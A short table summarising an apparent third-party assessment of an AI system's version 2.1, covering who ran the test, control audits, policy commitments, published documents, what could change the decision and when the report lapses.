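| Source of the result | Version 2.1 of the system, tested from March 3 to 7. Two people graded each answer. No values are estimates. |
| Who ran the test | An outside laboratory, which the developer chose and paid. It had access to the system but not to the model's internals. |
| Controls | Auditors found that all ten controls had a sound design. Eight operated throughout a three-month sample, and two had gaps. |
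| Policy commitments | Nine of ten commitments are specific enough for an outsider to check. |
| Documents | The developer has published 18 of 20 expected documents. This entry does not affect the decision. |
| What could change the decision | A revised system passes the same kind of test with new requests, without refusing more harmless ones. |
| When the report lapses | After 90 days, or earlier if the developer changes the model or its safeguards. |
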